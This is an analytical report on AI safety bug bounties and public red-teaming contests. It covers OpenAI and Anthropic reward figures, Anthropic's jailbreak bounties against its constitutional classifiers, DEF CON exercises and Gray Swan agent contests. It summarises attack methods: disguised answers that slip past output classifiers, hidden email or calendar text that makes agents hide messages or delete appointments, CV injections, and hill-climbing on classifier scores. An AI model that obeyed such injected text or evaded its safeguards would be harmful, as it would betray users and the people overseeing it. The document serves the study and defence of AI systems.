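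Google paid over $430,000 for AI reports in the roughly two years before it launched the new programme. That averages about $215,000 a year, or about 2% of the nearly $12 million it paid for vulnerabilities of all kinds in 2024. These figures don't show whether the share was small because researchers found few AI flaws or because Google rejected most of their reports.

Microsoft has widened its bounty mainly by adding products. According to ITPro, the bounty now covers all Microsoft products, including those that had no bounty before, and some third-party code. Quinn reports in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* that the company has also extended its programme to AI.

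### Comparing security and safety rewards

OpenAI's two public bounties have very different totals, but the safety bounty started much later. The figures below come from reports published at different times, so they do not all cover the same period.

| Date | Security bounty | Safety bounty |
|---|---|---|
| First day, April 2023 | 14 flaws, average $1,287.50 | Not yet open |
| Mid-June 2023 | 50 rewards, average about $786 | Not yet open |
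| Late March 2026 | 417 rewards, average $590.95 over three months | Two rewards, average $500 |
| Between late April and early July 2026 | No figure for this period | Six rewards, average $250 over three months |

The last row comes from the Forum post, which is undated. The post describes the GPT-5.5 biology round at its original reward, so it probably appeared between 23 April and 9 July 2026. OpenAI may have rewarded more reports since. Because the minimum reward was $250, an average of $250 means every reward in those three months was the minimum.

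Quinn and SecurityWeek gave the safety bounty's advertised maximum as $7,500, while heise online gave a range of $250 to $5,500. Both may be correct if $5,500 was the top of the usual range, since OpenAI's security page listed a usual range of $200 to $6,500 and a separate maximum of $20,000.

OpenAI raised its maximum reward for security flaws from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, as ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* reported. But the average reward in early 2026 was still below that of June 2023. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of $30,000, and an exceptional one $100,000. Bonuses for good reports and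 for repeat contributors can bring the total to $172,000.

OpenAI announced the increase along with plans for an outside firm, Cathedral, to test its defences alongside its staff. Pogorelec mentions no change to safety rewards. If the safety maximum is still $7,500, the security maximum is about 23 times as high.

This 23-fold gap is a poor measure of how important OpenAI considers safety. A single security flaw could expose the private conversations of a great many people, and few reports in either programme earn close to the maximum. In March 2026 the average rewards differed by only about $90. If a prompt injection report involves a serious security flaw, staff can move it to the better-paying programme, where it no longer counts as a safety report. The public safety figures also exclude the $50,000 OpenAI pays for a biological jailbreak and the money it spends on its own testing.

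The gap affects what researchers work on. Someone who can find both kinds of flaw has a strong financial reason to look for security flaws in ChatGPT, or to try prompt injection at Google, where the maximum reward is higher. Many people post jailbreaks online for fun, so OpenAI may learn about some model flaws without paying, but it can't count on the same people to spend days documenting an attack on an agent for $250.

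According to the Forum post, the most likely explanation for the small number of safety rewards is that OpenAI's systems are already robust. It also suggests that too few people may know about the bounty, or that OpenAI may be interpreting the rules narrowly to save money. The small number is weak evidence of robustness, because the reproducibility rule and the requirement for a remedy would keep it low even if agents had many weaknesses. ITPro has reported that outside researchers found a prompt injection technique that worked on Atlas.

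The post's most practical suggestion is that companies publish examples of reports they accepted and rejected, with the reasons, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Researchers would waste less time on ineligible flaws and could see whether companies were applying their rules fairly. OpenAI could start by publishing how many prompt injection reports it has rejected because the attack worked less than half the time.

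## Anthropic's bounties for universal jailbreaks

OpenAI has not said whether anyone won its private biology bounties. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run similar bounties since 2024 and has published how many people took part, how long they worked and what they found. Outsiders can use those figures to estimate how much evidence of security a bounty provides when nobody wins it.

Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced the first of these bounties in the summer of 2024. The company already paid invited researchers for finding safety problems in its released models. The new programme offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak and gave testers access to a safeguard that no customer had used yet.

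### Two filters and a marking scheme

The target was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by two classifiers. One checked the user's message and could block it. The other checked the model's answer as it appeared and could stop it partway through. Anthropic trained both on examples written by a language model, which followed a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). Such rules allow a recipe for mustard, for example, but forbid one for mustard gas.

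The code in the nickname of Sam Curry's Tesla either ran or didn't, but a jailbroken answer can be vague, wrong or missing the one detail that matters, so Anthropic needed a grading scheme. It had a version of the model without refusal training answer each of ten forbidden questions. A language model used these answers to list the key pieces of information for each question. A language-model grader then counted how many of those pieces appeared in a tester's answer. The answer passed if it scored at least half the average for the model without refusal training.

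Testers received the ten questions and a description of how the safeguard worked. After submitting a jailbreak, they usually learned which of their answers had passed and could try once more. The reward rose with the number of questions answered.

The marking scheme was easier to attack than the classifiers. In the best-scoring reports, testers mostly reworded a question until it looked harmless, or got answers so long that some of the text was bound to earn points. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores implied. That makes the pass mark generous, although the grader could also score answers too low.

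### The first bounty

About 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405, and 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 messages and were blocked at least three times. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers worked 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They based the estimate on usage logs, adjusted to match the hours some testers reported in surveys, so it may be too high if those testers exaggerated.

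None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions. Nine passed on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five, and no tester passed on more than six even with all their reports combined. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour of testing.

Sharma and colleagues argue that partial success of this kind would still hold an attacker back. If each step of a long project needs a detailed answer, and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting one, the chance of completing ten steps is 0.6%. They present this as an illustration, and it overstates the protection. Attackers got past the safeguard on the hardest question in only four reports and on the easiest in more than thirty, so the steps are far from equally difficult. An attacker stuck on one step can also look in a textbook or ask another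 company's model.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have released it as a product. A filter that refused every request would have withstood all the attacks in the bounty. Anthropic later built a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but the 183 testers never attacked that version.

One report did seem to have answered all ten questions. The output classifier had caught the forbidden text, but an implementation error let up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) reach the tester afterward. Sharma and colleagues therefore did not count it as a failure of the classifier. This is fair if the aim is to measure the classifier, though a real attacker would have kept the text. Anthropic learned of the bug because testers attacked a running system instead of a classifier on its own.

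A bounty can't catch every failure of this type. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the biological-weapons classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Bounty testers work on a copy of the model with the classifiers switched on, so more hours of testing would not have revealed the gap.

### Seven days in public

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added safeguards. To pass each of eight levels in turn, participants had to get a detailed answer to a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic offered no prize at first, but on the third day it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

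Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. The number of people who passed the first level was also 339, so the participant count probably excludes anyone who failed it.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. One had a universal jailbreak. Another came close to one, but had to feed the model parts of the last answer and adapt the method for some other questions. The remaining two used several jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the two advertised prizes and added $25,000 for the other two winners, for a total of $55,000.

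The automatic grader caused problems here too, refusing to mark about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those on the fourth question. Anthropic found that running the grader again would have changed 0.26% of all results. It re-marked the work of the two people who had stopped at the last level.

Anthropic points out that the demo was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from the grader whether an answer was good enough, while a criminal would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also kept the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them and retrain the classifiers against a new attack. In other respects a real attacker is better off, with months to work and possibly much more to gain than $20,000.

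The demo's result is compatible with the first bounty's, although it sounds much worse. If people find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, they have a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours.

### What 4,720 hours without a universal jailbreak can prove

In its report on ASL-3, the stricter protections it applies to models that might help someone make weapons, Anthropic lists red-teaming through the bounty as part of its analysis of whether the safeguards work.

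The simplest way to interpret a null result is to assume that testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of r per hour, with each hour independent of the rest. The chance of finding none in T hours is then e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when rT is about 3. Finding none in T hours therefore rules out any rate above 3/T with 95% confidence. For 4,720 hours, the upper bound is about one universal jailbreak per 1,600 hours. Because the number of hours is uncertain, the bound could be anywhere from one per 1,100 hours to one per 2,500.

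Ten people working full time for four weeks put in 1,600 hours, so the first bounty doesn't rule out a small, determined group breaking the prototype in about a month. Only one group has to do the work, because anyone can copy a jailbreak once someone posts it.

Even this bound is too optimistic if some testers are much better than others. Suppose that people with a realistic chance of success worked a tenth of the hours and people with no chance worked the rest. The skilled testers then worked 472 hours, and their failure rules out only rates above one success per 160 hours, or four weeks' work for one tester. Sharma and colleagues describe a group that ranged from professors and experienced contractors to motivated newcomers, so skill likely varied somewhat, although nobody knows how much.

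Duplicated effort also weakens the bound. Many testers begin with tricks they have read about, and repeating a well-known trick many times adds little to the first attempt. If testers spent half of the 4,720 hours repeating what others had already tried, the bound weakens to about one per 800 hours.

Attackers also learn, so their success rate rises over time, as the demo shows. If full passes had been equally likely on each of the seven days, the chance of all four falling on the last two would have been (2/7)⁴, or 0.7%. Some of the delay may have had other causes, such as the prize announced on the third day or the time needed to work through eight levels. But if Anthropic had closed the demo after five days, it would have had another null result to publish, and that result would have been a poor guide to what attackers could do two days later.

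Pay affects who takes part and how long they keep testing. An average of $20 an hour, with most of the risk on the tester, is unlikely to keep an experienced security researcher working for weeks. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that testers might have found stronger attacks with more incentive, especially since they were paid once an answer reached half the detail of the unguarded model's answer and had little reason to go further.

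### Thirteen against two

Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced a bounty round on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with rewards of up to $25,000. The round ended on 18 May 2025, and four days later Anthropic moved the testers to a new programme for Claude Opus 4. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) give results for four versions of the safeguard in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

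The first was the old design, whose output classifier checked answers without access to the question. Testers got past it by having the model disguise its answers so that they looked harmless on their own. Some of these disguises made the model much less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on a difficult science test, but scored 49% and 32% under two of these attacks.

Anthropic responded by changing the design. The second version, an exchange classifier, reads each answer together with the question. The third adds a first classifier that uses less compute and sends about a tenth of the traffic on to a stronger one. The fourth replaces that first classifier with a simple calculation on the model's internal signals, which takes almost no extra compute. These changes are a more thorough repair than blocking each reported prompt, and they were possible because the safeguard is a separate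 part that Anthropic can replace without retraining the whole model. OpenAI's objection that nobody can directly fix a model flaw is weaker when a system has a separate safeguard like this.

Cunningham and colleagues count a vulnerability as high-risk if one attack passes on more than five of eight questions. An answer again passes if it has at least half the detail of the unguarded model's answer. Their rate is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities divided by the number of queries testers sent. The last column below adds a 95% confidence interval for each rate, assuming the queries were independent.

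| Version | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Range that fits the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

Cunningham and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that the exchange classifier is substantially more robust, with less than half as many vulnerabilities per query. The counts are too small to establish that. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of the queries in the two rounds. If both versions were equally easy to break, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 24.5% chance of appearing in its round, for an expected total of about 3.7. The observed count was two, and a count that low or lower would occur about one time in four.

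The same calculation for the final version against the old one gives a probability of about 0.15. Pooling the three newer versions, which together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, lowers it to about 0.045. This is some evidence that the redesign helped, but the grouping was chosen after the results were known.

It also wrongly assumes that the rounds were comparable. For the last two versions, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with their marking schemes and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes should have made vulnerabilities easier to find, in which case the safeguard improved more than the counts indicate. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, which may have discouraged testers from submitting an attack that worked on six of the eight.

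Queries are also an awkward unit. Testers on the final version sent about 114 an hour, which suggests that some of them used scripts. If a tester used a script to send 226,000 useless variations of one prompt, the measured rate for the exchange classifier would halve, but the classifier would be no safer. Cunningham and colleagues remove users whom the classifiers rarely blocked, since those users may not have been red-teaming, but this does not remove unproductive attackers.

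More testing would help, but with equal effort on two versions, Anthropic would need to find about 70 high-risk vulnerabilities in total to have an 80% chance of detecting that one version halves the rate. Finding that many takes longer as the safeguards improve. Having the same testers attack both versions in random order would at least remove the differences in skill, questions and pay.

In the paper, four jailbreaks of the old design passed on all eight questions, and their finders reported an average of 27 hours' work. One jailbreak of the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours. These times come only from people who succeeded, so 27 hours is not an estimate of how long a typical attacker would need to break the old design.

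Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version and found no universal jailbreak, even when answers needed only half the unguarded model's detail. Under the simple assumptions above, this rules out rates higher than one universal jailbreak per 580 hours, a weaker guarantee than the first prototype's in 2024. The final version is still far more useful, because it would refuse 0.05% of real traffic, while the prototype refused 44%. It also needs only 3.5% of the old design's extra computing. There is therefore much better evidence that Anthropic reduced the safeguard's computing needs and refusals than that it made the safeguard harder to break.

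### Experts outside the bounty

In the bounty for the two-stage version, no single jailbreak got all eight questions answered in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert red-teamers working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

The footnote doesn't name the experts, but elsewhere the paper thanks the British and American government AI institutes and the research group FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the system. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving the government teams the classifiers' scores. This is a large advantage, because someone who sees the score fall from, say, 0.98 to 0.91 knows that the last change helped and can keep going in that direction, or have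 a program do it, while someone who sees only that a message was blocked has to guess what to change.

The footnote is stronger evidence against relying on a null result than any of the calculations above, because the experts attacked the same version as the bounty's testers. The bounty measured how hard the safeguard was to break for the people who joined, with the tools and information they had. Cunningham and colleagues don't mention any expert succeeding against the final version, but they also don't say how hard experts tried.

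Anthropic seems to agree about the limits of its bounty. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it wrote that it might in future need to stop attackers more sophisticated than its existing tests could simulate. It set a goal of building a method that would outperform the hundreds of participants in its bounty combined. Anthropic's *Previous goals* lists the goal as met on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early.

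Anthropic's automated attacker was compared with human testers in bounties that Anthropic ran on its biological-weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September 2026. In one bounty, testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for only one of eight questions and weaker ones for three more, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) reported that, across the eight questions and three generations of classifier, the automated attacker beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 cases and equalled it in the other. The attacker took 24 to 48 hours.

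Anthropic learned much less about security from the 430-hour bounty than the seven weeks suggest. Someone who saw only its results might have concluded that the classifiers were holding up well on seven of the eight questions. The bounty was still worth running because it gave Anthropic its only human results to compare with the machine's.

### The terms in 2026

The continuing programme pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, according to a May 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Researchers apply through HackerOne, and those Anthropic accepts can submit reports at any time. They get free access to a copy of the latest model with its current classifiers and a set of biology questions to try to make it answer. They may use the model only for authorised testing. The reward depends on how detailed and accurate the answers are, and Anthropic alone decides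 whether they reveal enough to qualify.

Free access means testers don't have to buy the system they attack, which was an obstacle for car researchers. They also don't have to attack it through their own accounts, where repeated blocked requests about biology would look like criminal behaviour.

People outside the programme can report universal jailbreaks related to biological threats through a form on Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page. Like OpenAI, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its ordinary security bounty. In 2026 it also opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that get its model Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. With it, the company proposed a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, because developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how dangerous a particular one is. Bugcrowd's taxonomy has long provided such a scale for software flaws.

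All participants in the biology programme sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it. They need Anthropic's consent to reveal the questions, details of the classifiers, the names of other participants or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has resolved. Anthropic may indefinitely store, share and publish whatever participants submit.

The ban on discussing resolved jailbreaks is stricter than the usual practice for software. It has a rationale, because a reworded jailbreak may still work on Claude and the original may still work on other companies' models. But those companies would benefit from hearing about such jailbreaks for the same reason. Under these terms, a tester who discovers that an attack on Claude also works on a competitor's model would apparently need Anthropic's permission to warn the competitor.

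## Open contests: from DEF CON to attacks on AI agents

Open contests accept almost anyone who registers, and many test several companies' models at once. Except for its week-long public demo, Anthropic limits its jailbreak bounties to approved testers, who attack only its own safeguards.

In an early contest in July 2021, Twitter offered bounties to researchers who could find biases in the model it used to crop images (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, 2021). The model predicted which part of a picture would draw people's attention. Entrants had to demonstrate a harm, and judges gave points for its severity and the number of people it would affect, among other things. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, altered computer-generated faces step by step to see which changes raised the model's score. The changes that raised it tended to make the faces slimmer,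 younger and lighter-skinned.

The first large public red-teaming exercise for language models took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Participants numbered 2,244 and attacked eight models in more than 17,000 conversations. The organisers' report concluded that attacks were hard to tell from acceptable use, because the most successful strategies looked like ordinary prompting, such as asking for a story. Developers therefore can't expect to stop attackers just by looking for suspicious requests.

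### A model that departs from its documentation

The 2024 exercise at DEF CON had one target, OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. OLMo ran with a classifier safeguard called WildGuard. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 people took part over two days and submitted 200 reports. The organisers paid $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

Entrants had to show that OLMo did not match its model card, a document that sets out what a model is for and how well it performs. The organisers had deliberately made the card's claims too ambitious. A panel drawn mainly from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, judged whether each reported problem was important, was supported by the evidence and contradicted the card.

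A single bad answer was rarely enough, since every language model makes some errors. Suppose a card says that a filter catches 95% of harmful requests. One miss is consistent with that claim, but five misses in 20 requests of the same kind would happen only about one time in 400 if the claim were true. This approach also helps with counting variants, because several rewordings of one jailbreak become evidence of a single flaw.

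Most entrants were used to security work, where one working attack proves a vulnerability, and many submitted single jailbreaks. During the first day, the panel introduced $50 awards for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 awards for systematic failures. Entrants could then mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, so the panel stopped paying for them by the end of the day. This frustrated one security engineer, who had relied heavily on jailbreaks but went on to win two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus. McGregor and colleagues believe the engineer would not have persisted without the early $50 payments.

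A policy researcher instead challenged the card's claim that OLMo supported all common uses, which could include legal advice. OLMo readily gave such advice, and some of it was wrong or invented, so the panel changed the card to rule that use out. The change illustrates the argument Brundage and colleagues made in 2020 that documenting a flaw is valuable even without a fix. However, the new wording only helps people who read the card.

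The panel also found an ordinary engineering mistake through the reports. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the event's software asked OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of sending a fixed refusal. This made jailbreaks easier, and entrants could not have known about it. McGregor and colleagues concluded that documentation should describe the whole system, not just the model.

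They also learned that judging takes a lot of work. McGregor and colleagues compare each report to a small scientific paper that needs peer review, and suggest filtering entrants by their record and publishing examples of accepted reports. They add that some reports need experts in law or medicine, and that a company that can't find such experts should consider ruling out its model's use in that field. Logging every prompt and answer worked well, because entrants could not mislead the panel by showing only the failures.

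### Forty-four jobs for an agent

Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, runs contests on an online platform called Arena. Its first, in September 2024, offered $40,000 for jailbreaking as many language models as possible, as quickly as possible, according to *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024* (Dziemian, 2024). In March 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began a month-long contest in attacking AI agents. AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored the $171,800 prize pool, according to Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*.

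Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Each of the 44 scenarios had a job for the agent, simulated tools and a goal for the attacker. In one, the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the attacker had to obtain someone else's records.

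This was a direct attack, in which the entrant talks to the agent and tries to persuade it to break its rules. Other scenarios used prompt injection. In one, a user asks a calendar assistant to find a sports event for the weekend. The entrant writes only the description of one of the events the assistant finds, and tries to use it to make the assistant delete all of the user's appointments for the year.

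Prompt injection worked much more often. The table shows successes as a share of user sessions.

| What the entrant wanted | Direct attack | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| An agent that pursues a forbidden goal | 7.0% | No figure |
| Forbidden content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| A forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All categories | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Part of this gap may come from the scenarios. The medical clerk's instructions forbade looking up other patients, while the calendar assistant's instructions did not mention commands hidden in event listings. But some agents' instructions did warn of such attacks. A recruitment assistant was told to give the lowest score to any CV containing a request for a high one, and the entrant's task was to get a weak candidate an 8 out of 10 by adding text to the CV.

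Attacks were judged by a program that checked whether the agent had used a forbidden tool, by a vote of three language models when the outcome depended on wording, or by both. Entrants could appeal to a stronger model and then to a person at AISI. Some false successes still got through. For example, one entrant who had to make an agent speak French against its rules passed by having it repeat "week-end" 100 times.

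Entrants eventually made every model fail in every way they tried. However, the 62,000 successes overstate the number of vulnerabilities, because many involved the same combination of model and scenario. The 22 models and 44 scenarios make at most 968 combinations, so entrants broke the average combination at least 64 times. The contest paid about $2.80 per success, while Pwn2Own Automotive paid about $14,000 per zero-day in 2026.

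Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. A single try caused a violation in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and for most models ten tries caused one in nearly all of them. An attacker starting from nothing would need longer, because these attacks had already worked at least once.

### Attacks the user doesn't notice

In a follow-up contest with a $40,000 prize pool, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, gave the user no sign of it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an email assistant what is urgent. Text hidden in a marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks normal, and the user misses the deadline.

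The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini in all of them. Even a 0.5% success rate matters for an agent that reads a lot of outside material.

Across all models, about 3.2% of attempts succeeded, compared with about 3.4% in the 2025 contest. The similar rates do not show that agents had failed to improve, because the later contest used newer models and different scenarios, and also required concealment.

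### Which attacks carry over to other models

Both papers tested whether attacks that had worked on one model also worked on others. In the 2025 contest, attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too, and models from the same developer had similar weaknesses. One template, in which an attacker only had to fill in the harmful request, worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and in 33% on models from Cohere and Meta.

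Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. The researchers suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions.

A simpler explanation is that some attacks may just be stronger than others and some models harder to beat. Attacks that beat the hardest model would then usually beat the rest, even if no deeper weakness is involved. Entrants may also have adapted attacks that worked on one model for use on another, which would make attacks seem to transfer more easily.

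Near-identical attacks that work across many scenarios and models are better evidence of a weakness that models share. In one group of 63 such attacks, the text told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. A single entrant wrote all 63, and they worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

Attacks also did not transfer reliably. An attack often failed when the researchers reran it on the same model where it had worked before. Entrants could try an attack several times and submit the attempt that worked, so a success in the contest shows only that the attack worked once.

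### Larger and newer models

Larger or newer models were not reliably harder to attack. In the 2025 contest, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not correspondingly more robust. o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities, but attacks on them succeeded at very different rates. Zou and colleagues found little or no correlation between robustness and release date, and giving models more time to reason made little difference.

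The 2026 paper compared attack success rates with scores on a difficult science test across 13 models and found a weak negative correlation of −0.31, which was not statistically significant. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.74 to 0.29, so more capable models could be much harder to attack or slightly easier.

There was some sign that more capable models from the same developer resist attacks better. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% on the more capable Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% on Opus 4.5. But Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the developer and its training methods matter more than capability alone.

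They also reran the selected attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest. On that model 16% worked, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. This probably overstates the improvement, because the selection included attacks that entrants had developed on 2.5 Pro but none developed on 3 Pro. The attacks also worked less often on Moonshot's Kimi K2 with reasoning switched on (30%) than without it (35%). The same bias makes this difference more convincing, because it would raise the rate for the reasoning version, the only one of the two that had been in the contest.

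These models are at least about a year old, and developers have released several generations since. The contests therefore show how robustness varied at the time, not which of today's agents is safest.

### The $300,000 relaunch

On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan launched a redesigned Arena and its largest contest so far, with $300,000 in prizes for prompt injection. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) names Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models, as sponsors. New scenarios appeared each week until 2 November. As of early December, Gray Swan does not seem to have published overall results.

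Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the contest among the pre-release outside tests of Beam, the company's first model. A company can therefore use a public contest much as Anthropic uses its private bounties, to help make the case that a model is ready for customers.

### Many attackers, one set of scores and a store of attacks

A contest's main strength is that its attackers adapt. A fixed set of test prompts goes out of date as developers train against it, and a defence that blocks every known attack may fail against an attacker who studies it first. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, published by CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, argues that contests give a better idea of how defences would hold up against real adversaries.

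A large crowd also includes people whom a company might never think to invite. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. In the follow-up contest, though, a few skilled entrants had a disproportionate effect on the results.

Unlike company bounties, contests can compare companies under the same rules. They also produce counts large enough to be useful. Anthropic compared two of its classifiers using counts of 13 and two vulnerabilities, whereas the figures for the follow-up contest imply roughly 60 successful attacks against Opus 4.5 and 1,700 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chance could not plausibly explain that gap, though differences in who attacked each model might explain some of it.

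Anthropic proposed that contest, and its models performed best. OpenAI, Amazon and Meta also helped design the scenarios that tested their own products. The entrants did not know which model they were attacking, and in most scenarios a program checked whether the harmful action had happened, so there was limited room for favouritism. Even so, the contest would be better if the tested companies had no say in the scenarios.

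Developers can also use the attacks to train and test defences. After the follow-up contest, Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the full set to AISI and CAISI. It published only 95 attacks on Qwen, none of which had worked on a closed model. Secrecy makes sense for attacks that still work, but this arrangement withholds some of the most useful data from other developers. The attacks that succeeded against Opus worked at least 44% of the time on every other model, yet Google and OpenAI would not automatically receive them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with individual reports, which recipients rarely pass on to other developers.

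### Prizes for volume

About three-quarters of the 2025 prize money, $131,000, depended on how many successes an entrant had. Entrants shared part of it in proportion to their successes, so a new kind of attack earned no more than another use of an old one. A further $25,800 went to the first person to break a given model in every way set for that week. These prizes encourage people to find one template and reuse it quickly, and give them little reason to spend a week developing a new attack.

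Gray Swan limited this by crediting each entrant only once per combination of model and scenario, but an entrant who used the same template on 20 combinations still got credit 20 times. For a smaller prize, given for finding harmless requests that an agent wrongly refused, each entry had to differ meaningfully from the entrant's others, whatever the model or scenario. Applying this stricter rule to attacks would have rewarded variety, but judges would have had to decide what counts as different.

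In the follow-up contest, successes kept rising at a roughly steady rate as attempts accumulated. That steady rise does not prove that entrants kept finding new weaknesses, because agent contests count a reworded template as a new success. At Pwn2Own Automotive, by contrast, many late entries were repeats, which suggested that the easy flaws were running out.

Other organisers have tried to reward efficiency. In a 2024 contest at SaTML, an academic conference on secure machine learning, teams tried to extract secrets from protected chatbots. The best attack was the one that extracted the most secrets in the fewest attempts, according to *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024). Teams also built the defences, and the organisers accepted 44 of 72 after checking whether they left the chatbot useful. That check keeps out filters that refuse nearly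 everything. Gray Swan's prize for wrongful refusals deals with a similar problem.

### Entrants who look for the easiest target

Entrants who want a high score will concentrate on weak models and easy scenarios, which can distort the comparison between models. Suppose attacks on a model succeed 10% of the time in an easy scenario and 2% in a hard one. The model's overall rate is then 8.4% if entrants make 80% of their attempts in the easy scenario, but 3.6% if they make 20% there.

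Gray Swan hides the models' names and, in the follow-up contest, showed the models to each entrant in a different random order. Between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models, so the robust ones did not lack attackers. Entrants could still find the weak models by trying them, and they made 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared with 12,000 on Opus 4.5.

Microsoft addressed the problem by giving bonus points for levels that few teams had solved, according to its *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025). That contest drew 370,724 submissions from 621 registered participants with a prize pool of only $10,000. Gray Swan could also make its published scores fairer by weighting every scenario equally, regardless of how many attempts each received.

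Both papers ran the same attacks on every model, which removes the effect of entrants' choices at that stage, but those choices still affected which attacks were selected. Most of the successes in the 2026 set were against the less robust models, so the set may contain few attacks that would work against a robust one.

### Scenarios that are too neat

In the follow-up contest, entrants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. A real attacker would usually have to guess what the user had asked and which tools the agent had. The organisers asked developers to switch off any separate filters, so the models were tested without some of the protection that customers have.

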